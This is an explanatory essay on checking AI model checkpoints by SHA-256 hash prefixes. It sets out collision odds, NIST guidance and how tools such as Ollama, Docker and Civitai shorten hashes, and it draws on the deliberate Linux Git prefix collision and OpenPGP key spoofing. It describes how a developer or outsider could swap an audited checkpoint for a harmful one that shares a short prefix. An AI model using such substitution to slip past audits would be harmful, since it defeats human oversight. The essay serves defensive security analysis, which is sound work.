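# Checking an AI model by the first characters of its hash

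## Hashes, short prefixes and the odds of a match

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Copies of the same file always have the same hash, and changing even one byte almost always changes it, so people use hashes to check that they have the file they expect. For AI models, the file is usually a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at one moment. A large model's checkpoint can be many gigabytes, split across several files, each with its own hash.

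A full hash is tedious to read, so people often compare only its first few characters, the prefix. This catches an accidental mix-up between two unrelated checkpoints nearly every time. It may not catch a deliberate substitution, because a forger can make many variants of the substitute and keep one whose hash has the same prefix.

### From a file to 64 characters

The usual hash function for this purpose is SHA-256, one of seven in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. SHA-256 takes any input shorter than 2^64 bits, which is far more than any model needs, processes it in 512-bit blocks and produces a 256-bit output. People write that output in hexadecimal, which has 16 symbols, 0–9 and a–f. Each symbol represents four bits. For example, 7 represents 0111 and a represents 1010. The full output is therefore 64 characters long, and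 the first eight characters represent 32 bits.

Suppose an auditor tests a checkpoint for dangerous behaviour and writes its SHA-256 hash into the audit record. Months later, a company that runs the model computes the hash of the file on its own server and compares it with the recorded one. *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification of Web Downloads* (Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same routine for ordinary software, where a developer posts the hash on a web page and users recompute it from the file they received. In the paper's threat model, an attacker can alter the file, which is on someone else's server, but not the developer's page. The audit record must be protected in the same way, because an attacker who can rewrite it can replace the hash and doesn't need to find a different file that matches the original.

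Meylan and colleagues point out that a match shows the file is the one the publisher intended to share, but does not guarantee that it is safe to run. For the company in the example, a match on the full hash shows that its file is the one that was audited. Any evidence that the file is safe has to come from the audit itself.

Checking only the first characters of a hash is common enough to have its own conventions. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, reads an eight-character hash prefix from checkpoint names such as resnet18-bfd8deac.pth.

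### Collisions, second preimages and partial matches

Cryptographers measure the strength of a hash by how much work a forgery takes. In NIST's *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, Dang (2012) defines a system's strength as N bits if breaking it takes 2^N operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. The number of bits a hash provides depends on what the forger is trying to do, and in particular on who made the original file.

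Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, even when free to choose both. *Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides (Jacobs and Daemen, 2016), illustrates it with the sale of a house. Eve agrees to pay Bob 300,000 euros, but she has already prepared two contracts with the same hash, one for 300,000 and one for 200,000. The notary signs the first. Eve later produces the second, and the signature is equally valid for it. In model auditing, a developer could similarly prepare a harmless checkpoint and a harmful one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for testing and deploy the other.

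Someone who can choose both files needs far fewer tries to find a match than someone who must match a given file. Each new file can match any earlier one, so the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of files. A hash of L bits therefore has an expected collision resistance of only L/2 bits, which is 128 bits for SHA-256.

Second-preimage resistance makes it hard for a forger to find a different file with the same hash as an existing one. In the lecturers' simpler version of the story, a contract is already signed, and Eve must find a different contract with the same hash. An outsider who wants to replace a model checkpoint after the auditor has recorded its hash faces the same problem. Because every candidate must match that one hash, the expected strength rises to about L bits. Meylan and colleagues name second-preimage resistance as the key property for downloads.

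The strength drops slightly for very long inputs. Drawing on an attack that John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier published in 2005, Dang puts the strength of SHA-256 at 256 − M bits for a file of 2^M blocks. That gives 232 bits for a one-gigabyte file, which has 2^24 blocks, and 228 bits for a 16-gigabyte checkpoint. NIST's current reference page, *Hash Functions*, has the same formula. The loss makes no practical difference, since 2^228 operations are as infeasible as 2^256.

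A partial second preimage is a different file whose hash matches the recorded one only in the characters that somebody compares. If the recorded hash begins with a103fe23 and the company checks only those eight characters, a substitute file whose hash begins the same way will pass, even if the remaining 56 characters are all different.

The number of characters compared limits resistance to this kind of forgery, however strong the full hash is. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), a University of York study of the number strings that messaging app users compare, treats a partial match as a second preimage against a shorter hash function. In one test condition, the attacker must match 15 decimal digits. There are 10^15 such strings, about 2^49.8, so the strength is 49.8 bits regardless of the length of the full hash. Similarly, if the auditor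 of a checkpoint replaced SHA-256 with SHA-512, whose output is twice as long, an eight-character prefix would still have only 16^8 possible values.

Dang writes that a hash cut to λ bits has an expected preimage resistance of λ bits "regardless of the hash function used". (A preimage is any input that produces a given hash, whether or not the forger has seen the original.) Dang gives its second-preimage resistance as the smaller of λ and the strength of the full hash for a file of the given length. For eight characters and a one-gigabyte file, these are 32 and 232 bits.

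### How the odds follow from the number of characters

If the hash of a new file behaves like a random draw, each hexadecimal character is equally likely to be any of the 16 symbols. A wrong file's hash then matches the first character of the recorded hash with probability 1/16, the first two with probability 1/256, and the first n with probability 1/16^n. For eight characters, that is one chance in about 4.3 billion.

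A forger trying to match the first n characters of a hash needs 16^n attempts on average, if each attempt independently has a 1/16^n chance of success. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to blockchain addresses, which are also hexadecimal strings. An address with a chosen three-character prefix is roughly 16^3, or 4,096, times harder to produce than a random one.

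The number of trials a search needs varies widely around the average. Half of all searches end before 0.69 × 16^n trials, which is about 3 billion for eight characters, and roughly 37 per cent are still running after 16^n. The York study uses the factor 0.69 for the "expected" number of hashes, but this gives the median. The mean is 16^n (2^49.8 in the study's example). The difference is less than one bit and changes no conclusion, but both figures appear in the literature and can look like a disagreement.

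A forger may have several targets, either because passing off a file as any one of r audited models is enough or because the person checking accepts a match with any of r recorded hashes. If the r prefixes are all different, each trial succeeds with probability r/16^n, and the expected number of trials falls to 16^n/r. The browser extension that Meylan and colleagues built accepts a download whose hash matches any checksum on the web page, and the pages in their survey had at most eight. They judged the loss of security to be slight, which is true for full hashes, where eight targets reduce the protection from 256 bits to 253. The same three bits are a larger share of the 32 bits in an eight-character prefix, and the expected search shrinks from 4.3 billion trials to 537 million. Each factor of 16 in r has the same effect as removing one character from the prefix. If a forger can use a match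 with any of 4,096 audited models, an eight-character check is as weak as a five-character check of a single model.

The table gives the formulas' results for three prefix lengths. The last column uses the halving rule for collisions, which covers the case where the developer prepares both files.

| Characters compared | Bits | Chance that one random wrong file matches | Expected trials, one target | Expected trials, any of 1,000 targets | Collision resistance |
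|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 4.3 million | 16 bits |
| 12 | 48 | 1 in 2.8 × 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 24 bits |
| 64 (full SHA-256) | 256 | 1 in 2^256 | 2^256, about 10^77 | about 2^246 | 128 bits |

These are counts of trials. They leave open how long a trial takes, which depends on what the forger is hashing.

Odds of 4.3 billion to one are ample protection against someone loading the wrong checkpoint by mistake, because that person makes only one attempt. They offer much less protection against a forger, who can choose how many attempts to make and show the person checking only the one that matches.

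### NIST's guidance on shortened hashes

NIST permits shortening a hash, and Dang sets three requirements for doing so: the full hash must be longer than the shortened one, the shortened hash must consist of the leftmost bits of the full hash, and it must be at least 2s bits long if the application needs s bits of collision resistance. A SHA-256 hash cut to 96 bits, or 24 characters, therefore has 48 bits of collision resistance, compared with 128 bits for the full hash.

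The document also warns that an attacker can exploit the ambiguity if two parties make different assumptions about which hash function they are using or how much of its output they keep. Dang makes the application responsible for ruling out this ambiguity. An audit record that contains only a string of characters doesn't rule it out. The record would also need to name the function and state how many characters to compare, because a company that checks eight characters of a twelve-character entry gets only the protection of eight.

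In a planning note of December 2022, NIST announced that it would withdraw Dang's 2012 guidance after moving the explanatory material to its web page on hash functions and the remaining requirements to its guidance for validating cryptographic products. The change log for the validation guidance, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, has an entry for those requirements under 25 July 2023 and no later change to them, although the latest edition came out on 20 November 2026. According to NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard*, some of the material will also go into the next version of the hash standard. In May 2026 NIST's catalogue still listed the 2012 text as final. Its withdrawal would not affect the relation between prefix length and strength, which follows from counting the possible prefixes.

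Dang allows message authentication codes as short as 32 bits, the length of an eight-character prefix, but discourages anything under 64. The 32-bit figure could mislead somebody looking for an official minimum prefix length. A message authentication code is a tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. A forger without the key cannot work out which tags are valid and has to submit guesses to the receiver, who can count the failures and change the key. If the receiver tolerates 2^12 failed attempts on a 32-bit tag, the chance of accepting a forgery is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million.

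Hashing a checkpoint requires no key, so anyone can do it in private, any number of times, without the auditor or the company seeing a failed attempt. The 32-bit allowance therefore does not support checking a model by the first eight characters of its hash.

A better yardstick is the strength that NIST expects of cryptography in general. The testing laboratory atsec reports in its *FIPS newsletter 2025 02* (2025) that a NIST draft sets out a strategy for moving from 112 bits to 128. An eight-character prefix provides 32 bits against an outsider and a twelve-character prefix provides 48, which is still short of 112 bits by a factor of 2^64. It would take 28 characters to reach 112 bits against an outsider, and 32 to reach 128. Against a developer who prepares both files, 128 bits takes all 64 characters.

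## The case that a short prefix is enough to identify a model

A prefix needs at least 28 characters to stop an outsider with the strength that NIST expects of cryptography in general. Popular programs for running models show 12 characters as a label, which helps users pick a model from a list, type it into a command or mention it in a post. The label only has to distinguish the model from others that the user might confuse it with, and 12 characters are ample for that.

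### Labels for people, full hashes for software

Ollama, a program for downloading and running language models locally, displays a table of the models it has stored. According to documentation on Mintlify, the ID column contains the first 12 characters of the model's SHA-256 digest, which "uniquely identifies the model". A typical row has the name llama3.2:latest, the ID 8934d96d3f08, the size 4.7 GB and the age "2 hours ago". The full 64-character digest would be twice as long as the other three entries combined.

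Other software can still get the full hash, because the programming interface described in Ollama's *List models* returns all 64 characters for each model. Downloads also display a short form. A transcript in KodeKloud's *Running Local LLMs With Ollama* shows a 12-character label beside each piece of a model as it arrives. Ollama then verifies the SHA-256 digests itself, so the user doesn't have to compare them.

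Docker, a widely used platform for packaging and running software, has a similar tool called Docker Model Runner. Docker's reference page for the list command does not give the length of a model ID, but the sample output in Arm's *Run AI models using Docker Model Runner* shows 12 characters, such as 354bf30d0aa3 for the small language model SmolLM2. In *Quick Bytes on Docker Model Runner*, a walkthrough from February 2026, Bhaskar S listed a copy of Google's Gemma 3n with the ID f45ebd23a7bf. The programming interface returned the full 64-character ID. Bhaskar S deleted the model by typing only the 12 characters into the delete command, and Docker confirmed the deletion with the full hash.

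The walkthrough also shows that an auditor needs to know what a label refers to. Docker downloaded the model in two pieces, one of about 8 kilobytes and one of 8.9 gigabytes, and neither piece's label matches the model ID. The ID therefore seems to identify the package rather than the weights file. An auditor who had recorded the hash of the weights file could not check it against Docker's list, no matter how many characters the list displayed.

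Docker shortens the identifiers of models and other items. pkg.go.dev's *stringid* (2025), the public documentation of the code that does this, describes the short form as a "convenience" and a match between two short forms as "very unlikely, but possible". The source file, Debian's *stringid.go*, sets the short length at 12 characters and the full length at 64. If two items share a short form, the lookup fails rather than silently selecting the wrong item, and the user has to type a longer prefix or the full identifier.

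Some researchers also print short identifiers for readers and keep the full hashes elsewhere. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on how language models handle long texts, lists the models it used with the first 12 characters of each one's commit hash. (A commit hash identifies one saved state of a repository, in this case on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.) The check in the experiment's software doesn't depend on these prefixes, because it hashes the weights files again before loading them and stops if a full hash differs from the recorded one. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of whether a model's internal activity reveals risky requests, also prints 12-character prefixes and supplies the full hashes with its reproduction materials. Readers of both papers can tell from the prefix which model the researchers meant.

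### Stable Diffusion's two identifiers

Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose weights anyone can download and modify. People who post its images often include a short identifier for the checkpoint so that others can find the same one. The history of this identifier shows that a short prefix works well as a label only if people agree on which hash it comes from.

A popular web interface for Stable Diffusion originally gave each checkpoint an eight-character identifier. The code in Hugging Face's *model utils* preserves the method. The interface skipped the first mebibyte of the file (about a million bytes), read the next 64 kibibytes and kept the first eight characters of that slice's SHA-256 hash. In a 6.9-gigabyte checkpoint, the slice is about one hundred-thousandth of the file. Two checkpoints that differed only outside the slice always had the same identifier, because the hash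 function received the same input for both. The one-in-4.3-billion odds of a match therefore did not apply to them.

In *change hash to sha256*, the interface's developer, AUTOMATIC, replaced this method with a hash of the whole file. The title is a little misleading, since the old method already used SHA-256, but only on the slice. After the change, the programming interface returned both a short hash and the full hash. A comment in a copy of the code on GitVerse gives the short hash's length as 10 characters, but it names the hash function as SHA-1 when the program uses SHA-256.

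For a while, people saw both the old and new identifiers for the same model. In the Hugging Face forum post *My model hash is different from others with the identical model*, the user tintinbananas had downloaded the checkpoint AbyssOrangeMix2 and got the identifier 0873291ac5. Posts elsewhere gave a87fd7da for the same file name, and images made from the same prompts looked different. Another user replied that the model was the right one and that the two identifiers were in the new and old formats. The images differed because tintinbananas had copied the prompts without the other settings. With the full settings, tintinbananas reproduced one image exactly, although others still came out different.

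Dang warned about this kind of ambiguity, in which two parties make different assumptions about how to compute a hash. Here it caused only a false alarm, which one reply cleared up. A longer identifier would not have prevented it, because the old and new methods hashed different data.

Tools also differ in what they hash. A comment in code on Hugging Face warns that adding descriptive notes to a model file can change its old identifier without changing the weights. A later identifier in the same code leaves out the file's header, where such notes are stored. *diffsynth.core.loader*, part of the documentation for the current image and video tool DiffSynth-Studio, describes a "model hash" that depends only on the names and shapes of the blocks of weights. The program can compute this hash almost instantly for some formats because it doesn't need to read the weights. But two checkpoints with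 the same structure have the same model hash even if every weight is different, so even the full hash could not distinguish an audited checkpoint from a retrained one.

Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, now records six identifiers for each file. In the example in Civitai's *Model versions*, they are:

| Identifier | Value for one 6.9-gigabyte checkpoint | Relation to the file's SHA-256 hash |
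|---|---|---|
| AutoV1 | 4748A7F6 | Different characters |
| AutoV2 | A5F58EB1C3 | Its first 10 characters |
| AutoV3 | 22D8CB95B807 | Different characters |
| CRC32 | DAEE95B7 | A different function, meant for detecting accidental errors |
| SHA256 | A5F58EB1C33616... | The full hash |
| BLAKE3 | 1A411D9B... | A different hash function |

Someone who compared AutoV3 with the start of the SHA-256 hash would wrongly conclude that the file had changed. Recording all six identifiers avoids this problem for someone trying to find a model from an identifier in an old post, because Civitai's single-file lookup accepts any of them. Its bulk lookup, which suits programs that scan a whole folder, accepts only full 64-character SHA-256 hashes.

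### The odds of an accidental match

If the hash covers the whole file, the chance of an accidental match depends on how many files are compared. A company that checks one file against one audit record makes a single comparison, so even an eight-character prefix is very unlikely to match by accident.

Black (2006), in *Compare-by-Hash*, argues that systems can safely treat two files as identical when their hashes match, although the argument concerns full hashes rather than prefixes. One example is rsync, a program that keeps two sets of files in sync. It compares only files with the same name, so hash collisions between files with different names don't affect it.

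Val Henson objected that hashes behave like random numbers only if the files themselves are random. This would matter for models, since a fine-tuned checkpoint can be very similar to the one it came from. Black replied that designers build hash functions to give unrelated outputs even for closely related inputs. Two nearly identical checkpoints are therefore no more likely to share a prefix than two unrelated ones.

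A public library of models is a harder case, because any two of its files might match. A library of n different files contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two hashes in each pair share their first k characters with probability 1/16^k. Two million files make about 2 × 10^12 pairs. Dividing by 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, shows that about 466 pairs should share their first eight characters. The table gives the same calculation for longer prefixes and the chance that one new file matches any of the two million.

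| Characters | Expected matching pairs among two million files | Chance that one new file matches any of them | Library size at which one matching pair is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 466 | 1 in 2,100 | 93,000 files |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1 in 550,000 | 1.5 million files |
| 12 | 0.007 | 1 in 140 million | 24 million files |

Eight characters are too few to give every file in such a library a unique label, though fewer than one file in 2,000 would share its label with another. With ten characters, there is about an 84 per cent chance that at least two files match. With 12, the chance is about 0.7 per cent. Doubling the library roughly quadruples the expected number of matching pairs, so even 12 characters would eventually be too few if the library kept growing.

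A person's own collection is much smaller. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and the chance that any two share the same first eight characters is about one in 3.5 million. With Ollama's 12 characters, it is about one in 230 billion. The documentation says the ID is unique, which is not strictly true, but nobody is likely to see an accidental match on their own computer.

*12 08 08 file hashes* (2008), a post on the programming blog cbloom rants, makes the same kind of estimate for ordinary files. Its author writes, "I don't care about my file hashes being vulnerable to attack", and wants only to make accidental matches extremely rare. The post rejects 32 bits, or eight characters, because matches become likely at around 65,000 files. It suggests that about 40 bits would do, which is the length of the web interface's newer identifier. At the limit given by the post's rule of thumb, the expected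 number of matching pairs is about a half, so a library that must avoid any match needs a few more bits.

### Duplicate checkpoints in Pythia

These odds apply to files with different contents. Identical files always have identical hashes, so even a short prefix can reveal that two supposedly different checkpoints are the same.

This happened with Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which published checkpoints from many points in each model's training so that researchers could study how models change as they learn. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six sizes of Pythia model to test when information inside a model begins to affect its answers. Before using any checkpoint, Xun's software hashed its weights and required all the checkpoints in a model's series to have different hashes.

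The check failed for the model with 2.8 billion parameters. Checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights, so what seemed to be measurements across training would have been repeated measurements of the same model. Xun discarded the affected file lists and used an unaffected version instead. According to the report, checking file sizes or confirming that the files load would not have revealed the error. Checkpoints in one series have the same number of weights and so about the same size, and a duplicate loads as easily as the right file. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, calls file size a useful first check but notes that files of the same size can have different contents.

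*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026), which Xun cites, compared five generations of the model's public files and found several kinds of duplication. In the third generation, every checkpoint was a copy of the final checkpoint from an earlier generation. In the standard version of the fourth, all the checkpoints were identical. In the standard version of the fifth, two of the file formats had the same fault, and the files in a third were copies of a sister model's checkpoints from the same training steps. Li reported that EleutherAI was fixing the files.

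The first eight characters of each hash would have been enough to find the repeated checkpoints. Eight checkpoints make 28 pairs, and if all eight were different, the chance that any two would share those characters is about one in 150 million. A researcher who saw the same prefix twice in the series could therefore be almost certain of a duplicate. Eight characters would also have been enough to find the copies of the sister model's checkpoints, though the researcher would have needed the sister model's hashes for comparison.

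Other errors in Pythia would have passed this check at any prefix length. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that one checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter model, labelled as step 116,000, contains weights from a different training run. The checkpoint is not a copy of a neighbouring one, so a search for duplicates would miss it. The researchers found the error by comparing weights. The checkpoints just before and after it closely resemble each other, but this one does not fit between them. A hash would have revealed the error only if someone had recorded the correct one beforehand, and then a short prefix would have been enough.

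Li also found evidence that EleutherAI trained one version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the wrong data. This version was meant to be trained on a text collection with the duplicates removed, but when Li repeated the early training, the standard collection consistently gave weights closer to the published ones. In the closest attempt, the distance from the published weights was 2.36 with the standard data and 2.63 with the deduplicated data. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". A hash of the finished checkpoint could not settle the question, because a hash identifies a file but does not record how it was made. Similarly, *The Entanglement Wall* had hashes for a compressed copy of a model but could not verify which version of the original weights the copy came from.

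### The assumption that nobody is trying

The case for short prefixes is strong as long as wrong files turn up only by accident. Black draws this distinction by asking whether "our enemy is just bad luck" or an intelligent attacker. When Black wrote, rsync still used MD4, a hash function so weak that people could find collisions by hand. Black still considered it safe for rsync, because nobody is trying to cause a match in ordinary file copying. For systems that might face attackers with large resources, Black suggested SHA-256.

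The same condition applies to each of the protections above. Docker's lookup fails on an ambiguous prefix only if both matching items are present, so it would find no conflict on a server that holds only a substitute. The Pythia check compares checkpoints with one another, so a substitute with different weights would pass it. The figures for two million files assume that nobody chose a file for its hash, as a forger would.

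## The case that a short prefix stops no deliberate forger

Some maintainers of widely used software hold that a short hash offers no protection against someone who sets out to produce a match. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and the version-control program Git, wrote in a mailing-list thread that "a short hash is simply not a secure hash" (Torvalds (2024), in *git-disambiguate*). He was responding to a 12-character match that another developer had made on purpose. An earlier case, with eight characters, involved the encryption keys of thousands of people.

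### Why Linux developers cite 12 characters

Git stores each saved change to a project as a commit and identifies it by a hash. The Linux kernel uses SHA-1, which is older than SHA-256 and produces a hash of 40 hexadecimal characters. A developer who fixes a bug adds a line that starts with "Fixes:" and gives the first 12 characters of the hash of the commit that caused the bug, followed by that commit's title, as in 0f0e35790295 ("cifs: during remount, make sure passwords are in sync").

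Developers settled on 12 characters because of accidental matches. Git originally displayed seven, which allow about 268 million values. By October 2010 the kernel's history held nearly two million objects (commits, files and folder listings), and Torvalds (2010) wrote in *Minimum git commit abbrev length* that seven-character matches happened "all the time". He had suggested 12 for the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks for at least 12 and notes that an identifier with no match today may have one in five years.

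On 5 December 2024, the kernel developer Geert Uytterhoeven proposed raising the minimum length of abbreviated git commit IDs to 16 characters. *Increase minimum git commit ID abbreviation to 16 characters* argued that 12-character matches were "imminent, or already happening". The kernel's history, including the stable releases, held more than 13 million objects by then, and the expected number of matching pairs among 13 million 12-character abbreviations is about 0.3.

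Torvalds turned the proposal down the same day. "Fixes" lines cite only commits, which make up about an eighth of the objects. His own copy held 1.3 million commits, and after 20 years no two had hashes that shared their first 10 characters. He also argued that longer identifiers would make messages harder to read, and that the short form is "for people, not machinery". A reader who meets an ambiguous identifier can use the title beside it to tell which commit is meant. Torvalds thought wrong identifiers were a much bigger problem than ambiguous ones. Many "Fixes" lines contain a hash that matches nothing in the main kernel history, often because the developer copied it from a version of the commit that no longer exists there.

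### A deliberate match with the first commit

Both sides had been arguing about accidental matches. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, was bothered that some people treated matches as a theoretical problem for the future, so he made one deliberately. His *Colliding with the SHA prefix of Linux's initial Git commit* describes a new commit, dated 14 December 2024, whose hash begins with 1da177e4c3f4. The first commit in the kernel's Git history, made in April 2005 and cited in 590 "Fixes" lines, has a hash that begins with the same twelve characters. The two hashes differ from the thirteenth character on. The search took about six hours on one RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card.

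When a prefix fits two commits, Git reports an error and lists both. A person can read the list and choose. Several programs could not, because they looked up the 12 characters automatically and had no way to handle two results. Cook names three:

- the program that checks "Fixes" lines in linux-next, the collection of changes planned for the next kernel;
- the program that reads commits for the team that assigns public identifiers to kernel vulnerabilities;
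- Cook's own scripts for measuring how long vulnerabilities last.

Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the kernel's stable releases, tried the commit on a local copy and saw the same failures. In *git-disambiguate*, Levin (2024) worried that the damage would be hard to undo because so many existing lines cite the first commit by those 12 characters. Cook kept the new commit out of the official kernel for fear of breaking other people's tools.

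These failures were visible because both commits were in the same repository. A server that holds only a substituted checkpoint would give no warning.

### Whether a title can settle the matter

Levin had written a script to choose between matching commits by comparing their titles. Torvalds answered that this works only against accidental matches, because anyone who can force a match in the short hash can also give the new commit the same title. Software can report several candidates, but a person has to decide between them. Git is unaffected because it uses full hashes internally.

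Torvalds's remedy for a malicious contributor was to stop working with them. Sending bad code is an easier way to waste the maintainers' time, and Git at least refuses an ambiguous prefix. Levin replied that they disagreed about less than 0.0001 per cent of cases, but still thought someone might try. Levin's concern was a repeat of the University of Minnesota affair, in which researchers tested whether they could get flawed changes into the kernel. A matching commit would be hard to remove once it was in.

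Expelling the culprit is a reasonable policy for a project in which every change has a named author and other people read it before accepting it. It is of little use to someone checking a model, because the comparison is supposed to reveal the substitution in the first place. A readable name doesn't help much either, because a forger can give the substitute checkpoint the original's file name, just as a forged commit can copy a title.

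The matching commit contained a real proposal, Cook's *docs: git SHA prefixes are for humans*. It would have told developers to keep using 12 characters where people read the hash, "even in the face of prefix collisions", and to resolve any ambiguity by the title. But the patch recommended the full 40-character hash for a line that developers write for a bug-tracking program to act on.

Kernel developers were still discussing the format in February 2026, when Alejandro Colomar proposed adding a date to each "Fixes" line. He had counted repeated titles and found one, "batman-adv: Start new development cycle", on 62 commits. Levin (2026), in *Add short author date to Fixes tag*, replied that an accidental match of both hash and title was too unlikely to worry about, and that Torvalds had resisted even a thirteenth hash character. In his message, Colomar made an exception for people who "really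 try".

Torvalds and Cook therefore agree about security. Torvalds kept 12 characters because developers use them to find a commit and then look at it, and Cook showed that 12 characters cannot do more than help developers find it.

### What four more characters would add

Matching n characters takes 16^n trials on average, so Uytterhoeven's four extra characters would multiply the work by 16^4, or 65,536. A six-hour search would then take 393,216 hours, or roughly 45 years, on the same card. Matching only eight characters would take about a third of a second.

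These figures rest on a single run, and the length of a search depends heavily on luck. If the average search for 12 characters took two hours, one run in 20 would still last six hours or more. If the average were 117 hours, one in 20 would finish within six. Cook's result is compatible with any average in that range. Four more characters multiply the average by 65,536 regardless of luck, so the average for 16 characters is between about 15 and 875 years.

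The 45-year figure applies to a single card that was already four years old. A thousand of these cards sharing the work would need about 16 days. Sixteen characters would have solved, for a very long time, the problem of accidental matches that Uytterhoeven raised. They would put a deliberate match beyond a hobbyist with one card, but not clearly beyond a large organisation.

All of these times are for commit records, which are short pieces of text. Hashing a checkpoint of many gigabytes takes far longer, so Cook's six hours do not apply directly to models.

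### OpenPGP's eight-character key IDs

Cook's commit was a demonstration that stayed out of the official kernel. A demonstration with OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing messages and software, spread beyond its makers' control.

Each OpenPGP user has a public key, which others need to encrypt messages to that user or check their signatures. People find one another's keys on public key servers, which let anyone upload a key under any name. Users can compare fingerprints to tell keys apart. In the version of the format then in use, a fingerprint was a SHA-1 hash, written as 40 hexadecimal characters. GPG, the most common OpenPGP program, displayed only the last eight, called the short key ID. The short key ID comes from the end of the hash, but it has as many possible values as an eight-character prefix.

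In July 2014, Klafter and Swanson announced in *Evil 32* that they had made a matching key for every short ID in the "strong set", a large group of OpenPGP users whose keys are linked by signatures vouching for one another. Each match took four seconds on a graphics card. They also showed a user requesting a key from a key server by its short ID. The server returned two keys, one for John Doe and one for Jane Doe, and GPG imported both without a warning.

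To push GPG's developers to drop short IDs, Klafter and Swanson published the whole set of matching keys for download. Someone else then uploaded them all to the public key servers. The pair revoked the keys, which marks them as no longer valid, and wrote that the upload had made the servers harder for everyone to use.

Developers began to notice the copies in 2016. In June, Peter Maydell warned contributors to QEMU, a program that emulates computers, about fake keys for some of its maintainers. In *Reminder* (2016), he said that somebody had deliberately built them to match the short ID that GPG showed by default, and that people had known for years how easy this was. In August, the Debian developer Samuel Thibault searched for his own address and found two keys with the ID 7D069EE6. One dated from September 2010 and the other from June 2014, the month before Klafter and Swanson's announcement.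 A reply in *Key collisions in the wild* (2016) traced the fakes to the pair's data.

*Fake Linus Torvalds' Key Found in the Wild*, a post to the kernel mailing list under the name 1471274895 (2016), reported fake keys for Torvalds, Greg Kroah-Hartman and other kernel developers. A reader's comment on the blog post *stop it with those short pgp key ids* (2016) listed the fingerprints of the real and fake Torvalds keys. The real one begins with ABAF and the fake one with 0F6A, but both end in 00411886. Anyone who compared the whole fingerprint, or even its first character, would have seen the difference.

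The fake keys also copied the details people might have used to tell them from the real ones. They had the same names and email addresses, and they were signed by other fake keys whose short IDs matched those of the keys that had signed the originals. A user who checked the signatures by short ID would have found what looked like the right signers.

The post called these "real attacks" but said that nobody knew who was behind them or why. Vice's *Wave of spoofed encryption keys shows weakness in PGP* also connected many of the keys with the 2014 project. It said the mildest result of using a fake key was a message that the recipient could not decrypt. The episode is good evidence that eight characters cannot identify a key when someone is making fakes. It is weaker evidence of how often attackers try this, since one upload of ready-made keys seems to account for much of the episode.

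### Longer IDs and the current standard

The current OpenPGP standard, *RFC 9580*, by Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, sets the length of a key ID at 64 bits, or 16 characters. Even at that length, it says that software "SHOULD NOT assume that Key IDs are unique", and notes that two different keys can share one. The warning is older than the graphics cards that made it quick to generate a key with a matching ID. According to the mailing-list message *including the entire fingerprint of the issuer in an OpenPGP certification* (2011), it goes back to the 1998 edition and was added because a colleague ran into a duplicate ID in the early days of PGP, the program on which the standard is based.

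Sixteen characters make it much harder to copy somebody else's ID, but they do not stop a person from making two keys with the same ID. The blog post *OpenPGP Key IDs are not useful* reports that David Leon Gil had made such a pair, and calls the attack trivial. In *Collision attack against long Key Ids*, Gallagher (2026) told a worried GPG user not to panic, saying that making a matching pair is feasible but matching an existing key is not, "for now". A person who makes both keys gains little by swapping them, because anyone who trusts the first key already trusts its owner.

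Gallagher's reassurance doesn't apply to audited models. An audit approves a particular checkpoint, not everything its developer might make, so a developer who swapped in another checkpoint with the same prefix would defeat the purpose of the audit. A 16-character check has a strength of only 32 bits against that developer, compared with 64 against an outsider.

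## The case for machine checks, signatures and attestation

Cook's patch recommended the full hash wherever a program would act on it. A third view is that software, rather than people, should compare the full hash in every check of a model, because it can compare 64 characters as easily as eight. On this view, who computes the hash also matters more than how many characters anyone reads.

A company that downloads a checkpoint can hash the file itself, but a customer of a hosted model cannot, because the model runs on the provider's servers. The provider could report a hash, but even if all 64 characters matched the audit record, this would show only that the provider knew what the record contained. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that such customers have no guarantee that an answer came from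 the intended model, and cannot feasibly rerun a large model themselves to check.

### Automatic checks in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter language model with help from outside contributors' computers, called workers. These workers generated answers to mathematics and programming problems. Prime Intellect's own machines used the answers to improve the model and then sent out a new checkpoint.

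A worker downloads each checkpoint in pieces from relay servers, reassembles it and computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole file. It then compares the result with the full reference hash from the training machines, so a forger would have to match all 64 characters. If the hashes differ, the worker discards the checkpoint and tries the next available one. It doesn't retry the same checkpoint, which would probably be out of date before a second download finished. No person reads a hash, which is also true of the browser extension that Meylan and colleagues built for ordinary downloads.

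The relay servers deliver both the checkpoint and its reference hash, so the check depends on those servers, which Jaghouar and colleagues treat as trusted.

A match doesn't show Prime Intellect which model a worker actually used. The check is meant to protect honest workers, who risk a penalty if they submit answers from the wrong weights. To catch dishonest workers, Prime Intellect needs evidence that doesn't depend on their own reports. It gets this from a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed in *TOPLOC*.

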